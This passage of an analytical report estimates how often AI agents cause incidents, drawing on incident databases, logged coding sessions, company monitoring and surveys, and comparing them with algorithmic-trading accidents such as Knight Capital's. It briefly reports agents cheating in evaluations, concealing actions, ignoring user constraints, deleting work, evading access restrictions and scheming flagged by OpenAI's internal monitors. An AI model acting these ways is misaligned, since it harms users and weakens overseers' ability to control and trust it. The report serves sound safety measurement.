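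METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, keeps a much shorter list. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. Of these, 18 came from METR's own evaluations, 24 came from public documents, and two were shared anonymously by companies taking part in its risk assessment.

Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from system cards, the reports that Anthropic publishes about its new models. A company that describes its models' misbehavior in detail will appear more often than one that publishes little. METR also chose the most interesting cases from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. The list is useful for studying how agents exceed their instructions or conceal what they did, but its length is a poor measure of how often they do so.

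| Source | How events enter | Number of records | Main difficulty for estimating agent incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Editors process public reports | 1,505 in June 2026 | Covers all AI and includes near harms |
| OECD monitor | Software classifies news | About 18,100 in October 2026 | Includes hazards and can split or combine events |
| AIAAIC | People select public reports | 2,249 in June 2026 | Includes controversies and other automation |
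| Agent Incident Registry | Researchers check sources and quotations | 487 by September 2026 | Many records are demonstrations without harm |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Models score posts on X | 698 over five months | Selects for signs of scheming |
| METR's list | Researchers select detailed cases | 44 | Many cases come from evaluations |

### More failures, more use or more reporting

The Observatory found 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold rise that Shaffer Shane and colleagues show is too large to be chance. The cause is harder to establish, because a public count is a product of three quantities:

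recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × chance that an incident is recorded

A 4.8-fold rise in reported incidents could mean that use rose 4.8-fold and nothing else changed. It could also mean that use doubled, the failure rate rose by half, and the chance of someone posting about a failure rose by 60%.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare the 4.9-fold rise with general activity on X. Over the same period, posts flagged as possible reports of scheming rose 1.7-fold and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI 1.3-fold. If the 1.7-fold rise reflects people's growing readiness to report misbehavior, a 2.9-fold rise (4.9 / 1.7) remains to be explained.

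That adjustment could be too large or too small. More failures would lead to more posts, so dividing by 1.7 may remove part of a real increase. But software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions*. If developers' willingness to share evidence grew faster than other users' did, dividing by 1.7 would remove too little.

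Wider use could account for the rest. Several new coding models and OpenClaw, a popular framework for personal agents, came out during the five months. If use by people who post on X rose 2.9-fold, the adjusted count would also rise 2.9-fold, even if the failure rate stayed the same. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp increase from December, when companies were adopting coding agents widely. The timing fits an increase in use, although recent events may also have been easier to find online.

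Later figures do not show steady growth. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), reports 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn of growing risks* (2026) calls the July figure a record, but 319 were recorded in the 32 days to March 12. July may still have been the highest calendar month, though its daily average was slightly lower than in that earlier period. Agent use is unlikely to have halved by June and then doubled in July, so publicity, new models or changes in how incidents are searched for probably also affect the monthly count.

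Eastern Eye also reports that a growing share of incidents received higher severity grades. If people had simply started posting about smaller problems, that share should have fallen, so this is weak evidence that reporting is not the whole explanation. But the grades measure deception and misalignment, so they are of little use in judging whether costly incidents became more common.

Counts from news databases are also hard to interpret. The 55% rise in incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database from 2024 to 2025 could reflect greater use of AI, more failures or more work by editors. On the OECD monitor, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which could mean that the technology became safer or that journalists wrote more about other AI subjects.

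Wider use probably explains much of the recent increase in recorded agent failures, because it fits the timing and would raise the count even if the agents had not changed. The evidence does not show whether the failure rate per session rose or fell.

Many events also never become public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes Axios reporting about OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behavior. Not all of these episodes caused harm, so comparing their number with a public list would not give a reporting rate. But they show that companies hold far more evidence than outsiders can see.

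Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports of safety problems and combines multiple reports of one event into a single incident. Kumar and colleagues note NASA's warning that these reports cannot be used to estimate the total frequency of incidents or a stable trend. The reports still help reveal how things go wrong, and agent databases can do the same.

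Reporting probably becomes more complete as losses grow. A company can quietly restore a deleted folder, but an accident that costs $100 million is likely to involve customers, insurers, courts or shareholders. Multiplying every count by the same number to correct for unreported incidents would therefore exaggerate the number of very costly ones. If 5% of small incidents and half of those above $100 million become public, multiplying by 20 would give the right count for the small ones but a count ten times too high for the large ones.

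### Estimating incidents that nobody recorded

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating the size of a population from the overlap between two incomplete samples. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A second catch of 80 contains 20 marked fish. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the original 100 are probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake, which gives an estimate of 400. In general,

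estimated total = (size of first list × size of second list) / number found on both.

The two lists could be two incident databases. A large overlap would suggest that both had found most of the events, while a small overlap would suggest that many events were missing from both.

Wang and colleagues provide the numbers for a rough attempt. They searched AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database for records involving agents and found 979. After removing 29 duplicates, they had 641 records from AIAAIC and 309 from the AI Incident Database. If they dropped the AI Incident Database copy of every duplicate, the original lists had 641 and 338 records, and the estimated total is

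641 × 338 / 29 ≈ 7,500.

Dropping the AIAAIC copies instead would give an estimated total of about 7,100. Either way, the 950 distinct records would be about 13% of the total. Chance variation in the number of duplicates could by itself put the estimate anywhere from roughly 5,200 to 11,200.

Wang and colleagues got a very different result in the same study when they counted only incidents with "agent" in the title. They found 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, with six in both. The estimated total is therefore 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53, and the two databases together contain 30 of these, or 56%. If the overlap had been as high in the larger group, the estimate there would have been about 1,700 instead of 7,500.

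The method assumes that being in one database does not make an event more or less likely to be in the other. Both databases depend heavily on published reports, so a famous failure tends to enter both, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. If the editors look for different things, the overlap can shrink and the estimate can be too high.

The estimate also depends on every event having a similar chance of appearing on a given list, and on the compilers recognizing every match. A deletion that made headlines around the world is much easier to find than one described in a single post. Wang and colleagues looked for duplicates by comparing titles and descriptions, which can miss two accounts of the same event written in different words. If they found only half the duplicates, the estimate of 7,500 would be about twice as high as it should be.

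The two lists should also cover the same population. Many of the 979 records were only candidates. Wang and colleagues later excluded 255 of the 950 distinct records because they did not involve an agent, a real failure or a breakdown between the agent and people. Their definition of an agent was broad enough to include an early Bing chatbot. An estimate of 7,500 therefore counts records that a particular search might find, only some of which would be agent incidents in the narrower sense.

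Undisclosed incidents cause the most serious problem. Suppose that 1,000 incidents happen and 100 reach the news. Two databases each pick 50 of those 100 at random, with 25 in common. Capture-recapture gives 50 × 50 / 25 = 100, which is the correct number of publicized incidents but misses the other 900. Kumar and colleagues similarly say that the 115 duplicates they merged cannot be used to estimate the number of undisclosed events, because their sources overlap and were not random samples.

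Wang and colleagues could more reliably estimate how many incidents their search missed within the two databases. They took a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had not selected and found that 23 met their criteria. That rate suggests the search missed about 230 incidents, in addition to the 695 they kept. This calculation works because every unselected record had a known chance of being sampled. A comparable estimate for all agent incidents would require a random sample of companies or agent sessions, including those without incidents.

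## How much agents are used and how often they go wrong

The companies that run agents can see sessions that incident databases miss, including those in which nothing went wrong. Some companies have published samples of these sessions, and researchers have gathered others from developers who agreed to share their logs. These records show how much agents are used, which the databases do not. But studies use different units, and the choice of unit can determine whether agents appear to be getting safer.

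### Actions, sessions, users and company-years

The smallest common unit of agent use is an action, such as one file edit or one command. A turn is everything an agent does in response to one message from its user, and a session is the whole exchange, which usually covers one piece of work. Coarser units include users and company-years (one company using agents for one year).

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions containing more than 229,000 user messages and 2 million actions, an average of about 13 turns and 110 actions per session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, describes a typical session as about four turns of around ten actions each, or 40 actions in all. A few very long sessions probably explain part of the gap, because they raise the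 average but have little effect on what is typical. An incident rate of one per million actions could therefore mean one incident in 25,000 sessions, at 40 actions per session, or one in about 9,000, at 110.

Suppose that agents cause 100 incidents in one year and 300 in the next, while use grows and sessions get longer. With the hypothetical usage figures below, the incident rate doubles, stays the same, rises by half or halves, depending on the unit in which use is measured.

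| Unit | First year | Second year | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-years | 1,000 | 1,500 | Doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 per company |
| Users | 100,000 | 300,000 | Stays at 1 per 1,000 users |
| Sessions | 1 million | 2 million | Rises from 1 to 1.5 per 10,000 sessions |
| Actions | 20 million | 120 million | Halves from 5 to 2.5 per million actions |

All four rates are correct. The risk would double for an insurer that charges per company, even though an engineer would count half as many failures per command.

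In an IBM (2026) survey of technology executives, companies that built controls into their AI systems ran 16 times as many agents as those relying on manual oversight, but had 25% fewer incidents. If both figures compare the same two groups, the incident rate was 25% lower per company and about 95% lower per agent. These figures don't show that the controls caused the difference.

The most useful unit for measuring accidents would be sessions in which an agent can change a live system, because other sessions offer little opportunity for a costly mistake. No published usage figures isolate those sessions, so the next best unit is all sessions, provided that the mix of work stays roughly the same.

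### Anthropic's study of agent actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) comes closest to measuring how often agents are in a position to do damage. It draws on Claude Code sessions and a random sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not link these actions into sessions, so it used a Claude model to classify each one separately, based on the action and the instructions and conversation that preceded it. The model assessed whether a person was involved, what safeguards applied and whether the action was reversible, and scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10.

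By these judgments, 80% of actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person was involved in some way in 73% of actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, so most of the irreversible actions may be harmless.

The share of actions with a person involved is probably an overestimate. Anthropic checked the classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. However, Claude had no access to reviews that customers did later in their own systems, so it may have missed some human involvement. Anthropic also could not tell real actions from simulated ones, so some of the riskiest may have been security tests.

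People were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. They therefore supervise agents less closely on the tasks where a mistake may be hardest to spot.

Even if only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, the share of sessions that include one can be much higher, because a session contains many actions. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a session of 40 actions would have a 27% chance of including at least one, and a session of 110 actions would have a 59% chance. The true chances are probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work, such as customer service.

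The published totals show only that between zero and 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible and have no safeguard and nobody involved. Multiplying the three shares (0.20 × 0.27 × 0.008) gives about one action in 2,300, but that assumes the shares are independent. Human approval counts as a safeguard, so the first two overlap, and companies may supervise irreversible actions more closely than others.

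### Growth in use and longer turns

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, over six times as many as in February, according to the company's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reported that the number had reached 20 million by late August.

The two numbers may not measure the same thing, because in July OpenAI began reporting Codex users together with users of ChatGPT Work, its agent for research and documents. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) points out that the company did not explain what counted as being active, or over what period. Some of the increase could come from existing ChatGPT users trying a new feature once.

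Use of Claude Code also grew quickly. 虎嗅网 reports that its annualized revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February to more than $14 billion in June. Yet the Loss of Control Observatory recorded about as many incidents in July as in the month to March 12, so recorded incidents per user probably fell steeply. Agents may have become more reliable, but people may also have stopped posting about failures that no longer surprised them. The mix of users also changed. OpenAI found that office workers other than developers made up about 20% of Codex users and were growing more than three times as fast as developers.

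The average Claude Code user now spends 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. In the company's February study, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Baumann and colleagues also found mostly short turns in a smaller group of Claude Code users, with a median of about 20 seconds, but one turn in 1,000 lasted more than 55 minutes.

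A long turn gives an agent time to take many actions before anyone checks its work. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting can stop a slow mistake, but it is unlikely to stop one as fast as the PocketOS deletion.

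These figures on sessions and turns cover only interactive use of agents. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, such as agents that other software starts automatically, although it describes this as a substantial share of activity. An incident rate based on these sessions should therefore leave out incidents from non-interactive use.

### Failures in logged sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured failures and use in the same data, 20,574 coding sessions that developers had logged publicly between September 2024 and April 2026. A language model searched the sessions for breakdowns, cases in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass removed reported breakdowns that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118, or about 0.8 per session. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

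About 90% of the breakdowns did no harm beyond wasted effort and lost trust for the developer, and another 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, about one in every 1,900 sessions. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 1,000 to one in 3,700.

Classification errors could affect the rate more than chance. In a test on 100 breakdowns, the model's rating of the damage matched the experts' only 64% of the time, and with only 11 severe cases, a few mistakes could change the rate considerably. The method also misses any damage the developer did not mention in the conversation. Even the severe cases included events that would rarely cost $1 million, such as deleted uncommitted work and an unapproved software release.

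The results also depend on the kind of agent. Agents inside a code editor had 0.132 breakdowns per turn, compared with 0.051 for agents that developers run from a command line. Command-line sessions contain more turns, so the gap per session is much smaller, with roughly 0.85 breakdowns in editors and 0.68 on the command line, calculated from the published percentages. Damage that was hard to reverse was more frequent on the command line. By the same calculation, there were six cases there and five in editors, or about 7 and 4 per 10,000 sessions. Eleven cases are too few to establish a difference, but a higher rate on the command line would not be surprising, because agents there more often deploy software and change outside systems.

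Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns per turn declined between February 2025 and April 2026. Some of that decline may have occurred because command-line sessions, which have fewer breakdowns per turn, became more common late in the period. Over the same months, violations of developers' explicit constraints grew as a share of all breakdowns. The failures that matter most, such as an agent ignoring an instruction to leave a database alone, could therefore have remained as frequent or become more frequent even as the overall rate fell.

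*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes 547 confirmed safety failures found in public bug reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It doesn't give the total number of sessions, so the reports can't be used to work out how often failures happen and are useful mainly for studying their causes.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI recorded about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months and tens of millions of runs of its own coding agents. Many of these alerts came from deliberate tests, and there were no alerts of the highest severity in real conversations.

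"Tens of millions" is too vague for a calculation, so suppose there were 30 million runs. The rate of moderate alerts is then

1,000 / 30,000,000 ≈ 3 per 100,000 runs.

If half the alerts came from deliberate tests, the rate in ordinary work would be about half as high. For the highest severity, the rule of three (used when no events are observed) gives a 95% upper bound of 3 in 30 million runs, or one in 10 million.

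If each of 20 million weekly users started one run a week, they would complete just over a billion runs a year. At the upper bound of one in 10 million, a billion runs would produce 100 events of the highest severity, so the record of zero is consistent with anything from none to about 100 such events a year. The upper figure would be 150 if OpenAI had observed 20 million runs, and 33 if it had observed 90 million.

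These are rates of alerts, which can occur without any loss. An agent may trigger one by trying to get around an access restriction, even if it fails. An ordinary mistake, however costly, would not receive OpenAI's highest severity grade, which is for rare behavior such as coherent scheming. The bound assumes that OpenAI noticed every case of the highest severity. If it noticed only half, the bound would double to one in 5 million.

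OpenAI's staff are also unusual users, because they work at a company that builds agents and has specialists to investigate alerts. A small business that gives an agent the password to its only database may have a much higher rate of costly mistakes.

### Surveys of companies

Surveys are a promising source of rates per company-year because companies can use them to report incidents that never reached the news. In published surveys, the share of companies reporting a damaging event ranges from a minority to nearly all.

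The Cloud Security Alliance, a cybersecurity nonprofit, ran two of the surveys. Zenity, which sells security products for agents, paid for one, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), and helped write the questions. Token Security, which sells tools for controlling software identities, commissioned the other, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), which had 418 responses according to TechIntelPro. Rubrik, which sells tools for recovering data and undoing agents' mistakes, supported the research in Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026). Khumalo (2026) reports on a fourth survey, from Cequence Security and Enterprise Management Associates. IBM, which sells AI systems and consulting, published its own results in the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026).

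| Company behind the survey | Respondents | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | Security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | Agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
| Rubrik | 804 senior managers at large companies already using agents | Disruptive agent-related incident so far | 98% |
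| Cequence Security | 202 technology and security leaders | Agent exceeded its scope, with measurable impact | 29% |
| IBM | 2,000 technology executives | Unintended or harmful event that needed human correction in the past year | Average of 54 per company |

Sample size explains little of this spread. If the samples were random, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points for the Zenity and Token Security surveys and about 1 point for Rubrik's. The choice of respondents matters more. Everyone in the Rubrik survey worked at a company that already used agents and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. The companies in IBM's sample had average revenue of $14.4 billion and about 33,500 employees. A company that large has many more chances to have an incident than a typical business, so applying its rate to every company would greatly exaggerate the total.

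Survey results also depend on how questions are worded. In the Cequence survey, 65% of respondents said their agents had acted outside their intended scope, but only 29% reported a measurable impact. The 65% could include respondents whose agents opened a folder they were not supposed to read but harmed no one. In Zenity's survey, 53% said agents had exceeded their permissions, and only 8% said agents never did. Zenity's chief executive described such violations as routine for nine in ten organizations, which seems to count everyone outside the 8% as having frequent violations.

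All five sponsors sell products or services that become more attractive if agents seem hard to control. This gives them a reason to choose broad questions and publicize the most alarming results, though it does not make the answers false.

A Poisson model can convert the share of companies that had any incidents into an average number of incidents per company. If 47% of companies had at least one incident in a year, the average was at least −ln(1 − 0.47), or about 0.6 per company. If 65% did, it was at least 1.05. Both are minimums because some companies have many more incidents than others. IBM's average of 54 is consistent with these minimums only if a typical company with any incidents had dozens, or if IBM's respondents counted much smaller events.

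Even 54 is too low under a literal reading of IBM's definition. Suppose 100 developers each run one agent session on 250 working days a year. At the rate Tang and colleagues found, they would have to correct an agent about 20,000 times. Executives are evidently reporting only the events that reached them, and companies probably differ in how serious an event must be to reach an executive. Many companies also do not know how many agents they have. In the Token Security survey, 82% had discovered agents in the past year that they had not known about, so even with a careful count of incidents, the rate per agent may be unreliable.

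The more serious incidents in IBM's survey are better for comparison with the public record. Respondents said that 17% of incidents took more than four hours to contain, or about nine per company per year. If 1% of those cost more than $1 million, the 2,000 companies would have about 180 such losses a year in total, but no accident caused by an agent appears to have a documented cost that high. Either far fewer than 1% of these incidents are that expensive, or companies have kept many major losses private. The published results do not give losses in dollars, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

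## Accidents in algorithmic trading

Securities firms let software trade with their money long before AI agents existed. In algorithmic trading, software decides when, where or at what price to buy and sell, often many times a second. Regulators or the firms often publish the loss from an accident, so a forecaster can count the trading accidents that lost more than a given dollar amount.

### Knight Capital

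Knight Capital was a US brokerage that accounted for about 10% of trading volume in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

Knight Capital's router, SMARS, took in customers' orders and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had traded the right number of shares. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares already traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

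In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a new program for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange. It wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to the router's servers in stages but missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. As a result, the flag started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

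The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when a Knight system began sending 97 emails to a group of employees, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Trading began at 9:30, so the staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and employees generally did not read them when they arrived.

Power Peg handled 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders to the exchanges for each one, no matter how many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades per customer order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

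Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers also held Power Peg, so they began malfunctioning in the same way.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. Together, these positions were more than 3,000 times the $2 million limit on the account that held them. No automatic control connected that limit to the router. Senior employees saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool did not raise alarms or display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

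The final loss averaged about $10 million per minute of faulty trading. If the loss grew steadily, a control that stopped the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million.

Knight had a smaller accident ten months earlier, in October 2011, when one of its desks quoted real prices based on test data left over from a weekend exercise. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not examine whether its other systems could also send bad orders. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the 2012 release could have prevented the larger accident.

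### Software faults and entry errors

Knight's accident was a software fault, because the customers' orders were correct and the router mishandled them. In an entry error, a person gives the wrong instruction and the software carries it out. Better software can prevent faults like Knight's, but preventing entry errors requires software that rejects implausible instructions.

On August 16, 2013, a trader at Everbright Securities, a Chinese brokerage, used a function meant to resend unfilled orders, and a software fault caused it to generate more than 26,000 unintended orders in about two seconds. The orders totaled 23.4 billion yuan, of which about 7.3 billion went through, and Shanghai's main share index jumped by more than 5% within minutes. Everbright's trading loss that day was about 194 million yuan ($32 million). The company sold related investments to reduce its exposure before it disclosed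 the error. China's securities regulator treated those sales as insider trading and imposed penalties of about 523 million yuan.

On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but mistakenly typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, which created a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell gradually through the day, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader canceled the order. The trader had seen a pop-up with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were immediately visible, and the trader could dismiss it without reading the rest. Citigroup lost $48 million, and UK regulators later fined it about £62 million.

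The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, fits neither group. An investment company used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to a US stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs then passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 9% from the previous day's close before recovering much of the loss within minutes. Exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices.

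A joint investigation by the SEC and the US futures regulator concluded that this sale set off the crash. The futures exchange disputed that conclusion, and prosecutors later charged a British trader, saying his fake orders had contributed. According to the investigators, the algorithm followed its instructions, and the damage came from how many firms' programs reacted to one another. A count of accidents at individual firms would therefore miss this kind of event.

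### How often trading accidents happen

The table lists publicly known accidents from 2005 to 2024 in which one firm lost at least $10 million through a fault in its own trading software or a mistaken entry into an electronic market. It leaves out attacks, unauthorized trading and investments that went badly. The loss figures come from regulators for Knight, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, and from company disclosures for the others. They exclude fines, and the conversions to dollars are approximate.

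| Date | Firm | Type | What went wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | Mizuho Securities | Entry error | Offered 610,000 shares at 1 yen instead of one share at 610,000 yen; an exchange fault blocked the cancellation | $340 million |
| May 2012 | UBS | Software fault | Systems resent orders for Facebook shares when Nasdaq failed to confirm them | $350 million |
| August 2012 | Knight Capital | Software fault | Incomplete release started old code | $460 million |
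| August 2013 | Everbright Securities | Software fault | Resend function generated unintended orders | $32 million |
| August 2013 | Goldman Sachs | Software fault | Configuration error sent out mispriced options orders | $38 million |
| December 2013 | HanMag Securities | Entry error | Wrong value in an automated options program | $44 million |
| April 2020 | Interactive Brokers | Software fault | System could not handle negative oil prices | $104 million |
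| May 2022 | Citigroup | Entry error | Wrong field turned a $58 million sale into $444 billion | $48 million |

Eight accidents in 20 years is a rate of 0.4 a year. Under the Poisson model, the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.79 a year. If the true rate were 0.17, the chance of eight or more accidents in 20 years would be 2.5%, and if it were 0.79, the chance of eight or fewer would be 2.5%. At a rate of 0.4, the chance of at least one accident in any given year is 33%.

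Software faults account for five of the eight accidents, or 0.25 a year. Four accidents cost more than $100 million, or 0.2 a year, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.51. None cost more than $1 billion, so that rate is below about 0.15 a year by the rule of three. Including fines would put Everbright and Citigroup above $100 million too, raising that count from four to six.

The list is probably incomplete. Private trading firms and hedge funds have little reason to publish an embarrassing loss, and accidents that the English-language press didn't cover are easier to miss. If half of all such accidents became public, the true rate would be 0.8 a year. Including 2025 and 2026 would make the list less complete, since details can take years to appear. For example, UK regulators published their findings on Citigroup two years after the event.

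Including two borderline cases would raise the rate from 0.4 to 0.5 incidents a year. A coding error in an investment model at AXA Rosenberg, a fund manager, cost its clients about $217 million, but the losses built up over many months. In June 2024, Interactive Brokers lost about $48 million by taking over losing trades that its customers had made during a technical failure at the New York Stock Exchange.

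A larger problem is that five of the eight accidents happened in 2012 and 2013. At a steady rate of 0.4 a year, the chance of five or more in those two years would be about 0.1%. Choosing the busiest years after seeing the data makes the cluster look more surprising than it is, but the chance of one like it in any two neighboring years is still below about 3%. The five accidents involved different systems in three countries, so a shared fault is unlikely to explain them. Knight's collapse may have made journalists and regulators more alert to similar events, or firms may have been automating faster than they added controls. In either case, the Poisson interval is too narrow because it is based on a constant rate.

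The exposure behind the worldwide rate is also unclear, since there is no consistent count of firms using electronic trading across all these countries. The United States has a usable figure. In the SEC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Extension* (2025), the regulator estimates that 500 broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, have direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system. If that number had been constant from 2012 to 2024, there would have been 6,500 company-years of exposure. Four of the accidents in the table happened in US markets during that period (UBS, Knight, Goldman Sachs and Interactive Brokers), which gives

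4 / 6,500 ≈ 1 accident per 1,600 company-years.

The Poisson interval runs from about one in 6,000 to one in 630. There may have been more firms in earlier years, which would make the rate lower. The SEC counted 4,757 registered broker-dealers of all kinds in 2010 and 3,354 in 2024.

An average per firm also doesn't account for large differences in size. Knight handled about a tenth of the US market's trading, so it had far more opportunities for a large mistake than a small brokerage. A rate per order or per dollar traded would separate the effect of size from the quality of a firm's controls, but calculating it would require trading volumes for every firm.

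### Whether controls made accidents rarer

The main US rule against such accidents, the SEC's Market Access Rule, was already in place when Knight failed. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and Knight had to comply with its main provisions from July 2011. The rule requires broker-dealers to have automatic checks that block erroneous orders and orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset financial limit. Firms must also review their controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

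Knight had carried out a review and concluded that it complied with the rule. The review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is weaker than certifying that it did comply. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule.

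After the Flash Crash, US exchanges also introduced circuit breakers for individual stocks, which pause trading when a price moves too far too fast. In 2013, they began replacing these with price bands that block trades outside a moving range. Both measures limit price changes, but a firm can also lose a lot of money through many trades at fairly normal prices. Knight's trades helped move 75 of the 154 stocks by more than 5%, and 37 of those by more than 10%. A limit on the firm's total position would have taken effect much sooner than a breaker set at 10%, which would probably not have stopped most of the unwanted trading.

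It is hard to tell whether these controls reduced the number of accidents. The table lists six accidents worldwide in the nine years from 2005 to 2013 and two in the eleven years from 2014 to 2024, so the rate fell from 0.67 to 0.18 a year. If the true rate had never changed, the chance of two or fewer of the eight accidents falling in the later period would be about 9%. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the later period starts right after a cluster of accidents. But automated trading continued to spread after 2013, so accidents per trade may have fallen more than accidents per year.

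Splitting the US cases at July 2011, when firms had to start complying with the Market Access Rule, gives the opposite impression. The table contains no US accidents before that date and four after it, but the rule is unlikely to have caused them. There is about a 20% chance that all four would fall in the later period by luck alone, and the Interactive Brokers failure involved oil futures, which the rule does not cover.

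Serious accidents probably became rarer after 2013, but not only because of the Market Access Rule. Firms had also seen a competitor nearly ruined in 45 minutes, which gave them a strong reason to improve their controls whether or not a regulator required it.

### Mandatory reports from exchanges

The SEC adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI) in November 2014. It requires the organizations that run the US securities markets, such as exchanges, clearing agencies and large alternative trading systems, to report disruptions, intrusions and failures to comply with market rules. Because reporting is mandatory, the SEC's count of these events should depend much less on publicity than a count drawn from the news.

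eCFR's *Obligations related to SCI events*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out the procedure. An organization must notify the SEC as soon as its responsible staff have reason to believe that an event has occurred, and submit a written report within 24 hours. A final report must estimate how many parties lost money and how much they lost in total. Disruptions and intrusions with little or no impact go into quarterly summaries instead.

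In its *Reg. SCI and Form SCI Supporting Statement 2024* (2024), the SEC estimates that the 48 organizations under the regulation each average five events a year with more than a minimal impact, or about 240 in total. That rate is thousands of times the rate of large losses at US broker-dealers, which is one per 1,600 company-years. The comparison is rough because the two groups do different work, but most of the gap probably comes from the different thresholds, since an exchange must report a short outage even if nobody loses $10 million.

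The figure of five is less precise than a published count because it is an estimate by SEC staff, based on their experience with the notifications they receive. The SEC uses it to estimate how much paperwork the regulation creates. In 2015, when the regulation was new, the SEC expected 45 events a year per organization: 24 disruptions, 20 compliance problems and one intrusion. The SEC's *Reg. SCI and Form SCI Supporting Statement 2021* (2021) already used five. The change from 45 to five therefore corrects a forecast and does not show a ninefold improvement in reliability. The figure has not changed since 2021, but the SEC may simply have carried it forward, so this does not show that the rate was stable.

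An earlier, largely voluntary SEC program recorded 175 incidents in 2011. One organization commenting on the proposed regulation predicted that reportable events would rise at least tenfold, to 1,750 or more. The current estimate of about 240 is much closer to the old total, although the two programs covered different organizations and used different definitions.

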